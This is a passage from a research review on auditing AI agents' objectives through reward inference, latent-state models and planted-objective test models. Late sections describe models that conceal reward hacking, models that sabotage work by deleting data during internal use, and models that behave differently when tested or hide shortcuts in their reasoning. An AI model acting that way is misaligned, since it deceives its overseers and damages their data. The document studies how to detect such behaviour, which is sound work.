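Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, infer a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single best one. Each observation is a pair of answers to the same prompt, one from the trained model and one from the baseline. The method assumes that

P(trained model's answer is the better one) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × θ · d))

where d is the difference between the two answers' features, θ is the list of reward weights and α is a fixed scale. This is the logistic rule from the wheel task, with features of text in place of stripes. The researchers start from a normal prior centered on zero and update it with five batches of pairs in turn.

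For the toxicity reward, the inferred reward ranked 75.2% of pairs correctly with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 77.3% with an 8-billion-parameter one. For a helpfulness reward, it ranked 72.5% and 72.9% correctly. The distribution over the weights narrowed with every batch, which shows that some weights fit the data better than others. But it would also narrow if a weighted sum of these features were the wrong form for the reward.

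The remaining uncertainty helps spot unfamiliar text. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, the uncertainty separated the affected answers from the others with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A toxicity classifier scored below 0.6. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between the uncertainty about a text's reward and its distance from the texts used in fitting. Much of this follows from the formula, because errors in the weights have a larger effect when the features are further from average.

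The most demanding test was to train a baseline model on the inferred reward. With the reward from the first batch, the model produced fragments such as "Edit. And", which avoid toxic words by having almost no content. Rewards from later batches reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did, and the text stayed fluent. Training exposes mistakes that a ranking test can miss, because it pushes the model toward whatever the reward overvalues.

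#### What a single reward can miss

Both studies infer one reward function per trained model, and Bou and colleagues leave multiple objectives to future work. Suppose a model follows one objective on 80% of prompts and the opposite objective on the other 20%, and makes the choice that fits the current objective 90% of the time. The best single reward would predict 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of its choices. It would predict the same share for a model that has only one objective and follows it 74% of the time.

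This is the puzzle of the mouse's lapses again, and the solution is similar. The auditor should check whether the errors cluster in certain kinds of prompt. A model with several goal components could do this by replacing the single prediction with

sum over k of g_k(prompt) × 1 / (1 + e^(−α × θ_k · d))

where g_k(prompt) is the probability that objective k is active for that prompt. The data would then have to determine both the objectives and the contexts in which each applies. Letting g depend on the answers as well would bring back the vacuous fit, since the model could pick an objective to suit each answer.

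### Latent states that are not objectives

Other studies fit models with several latent states to language models' behavior but do not infer rewards. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 long series of test questions within a single conversation. They fitted hidden Markov models to the record of right and wrong answers. For Claude's answers to reading and reasoning questions, they chose a model with three states, with success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%. The estimated probabilities of staying in each state imply that these states last about 45, 21 and 16 questions.

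The evidence for these states is weak. Three states made the entire held-out record only 24% more probable than a single state did, a gain of about 0.3 bits. The same comparison for the example mouse in the wheel task gave a gain of 117 bits. When the researchers refitted the three-state model to shuffled answers, its reliability estimate and the uncertainty around it barely changed, even though shuffling the questions should have destroyed any real persistence. They caution against reading their choice of three as the true number of states. For two of the four combinations of model and subject, a single state predicted best.

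A language model's internal activity gives more detail than a record of its right and wrong answers. In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of language models at the end of each sentence of the models' written reasoning. They fitted a switching model to this activity, in which each latent state has its own rule for how the activity changes from one sentence to the next. They chose the number of states by BIC. They compared four language models that had received extra training in reasoning with four that had not.

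After reasoning training, the average stay probability rose from 0.70 to 0.82 in one pair of models and from 0.74 to 0.79 in another, but hardly changed in the other two. The title's claim about persistence therefore holds more clearly for some models than others. The transition matrices, however, moved further from random switching in all four pairs. Shuffling the sentences removed the switching model's advantage over a simpler one, so the order of the reasoning mattered. Transferring the inferred dynamics to models without reasoning training improved their answers to hard problems.

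The states corresponded to stages of reasoning, and a model can move between stages without changing its objective, as when it sets up an equation and then checks the result. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025), which uses a similar switching model, suggests that some states could be misaligned. To test that, researchers would have to link a state to harmful choices and show that changing the state changes those choices.

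### Models with planted objectives

Auditing methods need to be tested on cases where the answer is known. In a 2025 experiment, four teams investigated a language model that its developers had trained to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal that it did so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a similar model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* so that others could test their auditing methods on it.

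Anthropic trained three models that are even better suited to studying alternating objectives. The models sabotaged work, for example by deleting data, when Anthropic used them internally, but generally not elsewhere. Auditors then examined them in a blind test. A method with several goal components should assign internal and other uses to different components without labels showing which is which. These models would be a useful test of that, although a planted behavior may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

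### A step-by-step audit

A sensible first audit would use a much smaller agent. Suppose an agent moves around a 7 × 7 grid with a red square, a blue square and a lamp. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the red square while the lamp is on, or the blue square while it is off, and starts again from a random square. The lamp changes with a probability of 0.05 after each step, so each setting lasts 20 steps on average. The auditor leaves the lamp's state out of the fitted model and later uses it to check the inferred switches, much as researchers used pupil size in mice.

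The audit also needs comparison agents:

- an agent whose policy the auditor calculates directly from the two rewards
- an agent trained on one fixed reward function that values both squares
- an agent that wanders according to fixed turning habits

The calculated policy is necessary because training an agent on two rewards doesn't guarantee that it will learn two goals. The number of rewards and goals also differed in the maze network, which was trained on one reward but learned to pursue two destinations. PRISM's test on a simulated agent that sometimes gives up is a good model for this part of the audit because the researchers knew both of the agent's policies.

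Next, the auditor runs the agent 100 times from each of the 49 squares under each of the two initial lamp settings, for 9,800 runs in total, and logs every location, action and lamp setting. The auditor fits models with K from 1 to 6, using many random starts, and scores them on whole runs left out of the fit. The score for each action must depend only on earlier steps. For each K, the auditor also fits a model that tabulates action probabilities in each latent state. If this table predicts as well, the log supports switching but provides no evidence of goals.

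An auditor who knows the rewards can also calculate how much a second component should help. Suppose the two goals call for opposite moves at half the squares, and the agent makes the right move for its active goal 90% of the time. At those squares, a one-component model can do no better than assign each move a probability of 50%. A model given the active goal would gain 0.53 bits per step there, or 0.27 bits on average over the whole grid. A model that has to infer the goal should gain somewhat less. If a third component adds only 0.01 bits, it probably corrects a small flaw in the model.

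The auditor then changes the grid by adding walls and moving the colored squares, and predicts the agent's behavior from the inferred rewards. These predictions should be more accurate than those from a copy of the old policy. This works only if the inferred rewards depend on features such as "red" instead of coordinates. The new grids should also separate features that always occurred together in training. If the red square was always on the left, the agent may have learned to go left instead of going to red squares.

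To compare the results with the known answer, the auditor should check that K is 2, that the inferred switches follow the lamp, and that policies based on the inferred rewards earn nearly as much true reward as the best policies. Comparing the raw reward numbers would be misleading, since different numbers can lead to the same behavior. The auditor should repeat the procedure on many separately trained agents. Even if the method finds a single goal in each of 20 agents trained on one fixed reward, its false alarm rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

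Finally, the auditor can save the agent in the middle of a run, switch the lamp and continue from the same point. This would show whether the lamp causes the change of destination. The auditor can then copy internal activity from a run with the lamp off into a run with the lamp on, and check whether the agent turns toward the blue square. Copying from another run with the lamp on provides the control, as in the cheese experiment.

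A well-trained agent may prepare for the next change of the lamp, for example by staying between the two squares. HIQL would then probably misestimate the agent's rewards, because it assumes that the agent plans as if its current goal will last forever. Training another agent with a lamp that never changes during a run would show how much this assumption distorts the inferred rewards.

### What is easier than with mice

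A mouse takes about 34 sessions to complete 3,000 trials of the wheel task, but a simulated agent can produce millions of steps. The fewest-switches algorithm needed 8 million runs, but these total 400 million steps, only twice as many as it took to train the maze network. Many agents also compute a probability for every action, so an auditor can read the policy directly and may not need to estimate it from runs.

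An auditor can test whether a single switch was abrupt by saving the agent at each step around the switch and running 1,000 copies from each point, which is enough to estimate each action's probability to within about 3 percentage points. In animals, it is almost impossible to determine whether a single switch was abrupt. In a simulated environment, the auditor also knows exactly where each action leads, which removes one source of error in the inferred rewards. The auditor knows the discount factor used in training too, but the agent may not have learned to plan with it.

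The other large advantage of auditing a trained network is access to its internals. Vastola and Rajan cite a 2026 study that found activity corresponding to latent states in a frontal region of the mouse brain. Neuroscientists can record only some of a mouse's neurons and control them roughly. Researchers can record and overwrite any number in a network, although they still have to work out what the numbers represent.

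### What is harder than with mice

Each goal component has 508 rewards in the labyrinth, but 65,536 in PRISM's version of the robot data. A table of rewards can't work for language models, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 10^94 possible answers of 20 tokens.

An auditor therefore has to compress the behavior first. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort an agent's actions and their results into categories, then learned a Markov chain of the agent's strategies from 20 runs on each of 12 tasks. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write reward functions as code from expert demonstrations, for tasks that included operating an Android device. An auditor can read this code, and it can apply to situations that no table lists. But if the categories or code leave out what triggers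 a switch, the audit may miss the second objective or describe it wrongly.

Auditors can also miss behavior that appears only in rare situations. If an agent behaves differently on one prompt in 1,000, an auditor who tries 3,000 random prompts has a 5% chance of never seeing it. An auditor who tested the maze network only on mazes like those in its training would have had no good way to tell whether its goal was the cheese or the corner. Auditors should therefore deliberately vary the context and not assume that good behavior in one setting carries over to another.

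An agent may also behave differently because someone is testing it. Mice react to experimenters too, but they have not been trained to conceal a goal. If a language model can tell an audit from ordinary use, the audit becomes one of the contexts that determine which objective the model pursues. More tests would then only add data about how the model behaves when tested. Logs from ordinary use would help, as would tests that closely resemble ordinary use.

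Training can change a language model's written reasoning, so auditors who use that reasoning to label the model's goals need to check the labels against what the model does. If developers penalized a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, for example, it might learn to take them without mentioning them. An auditor who relied on the reasoning alone would then miss those shortcuts.
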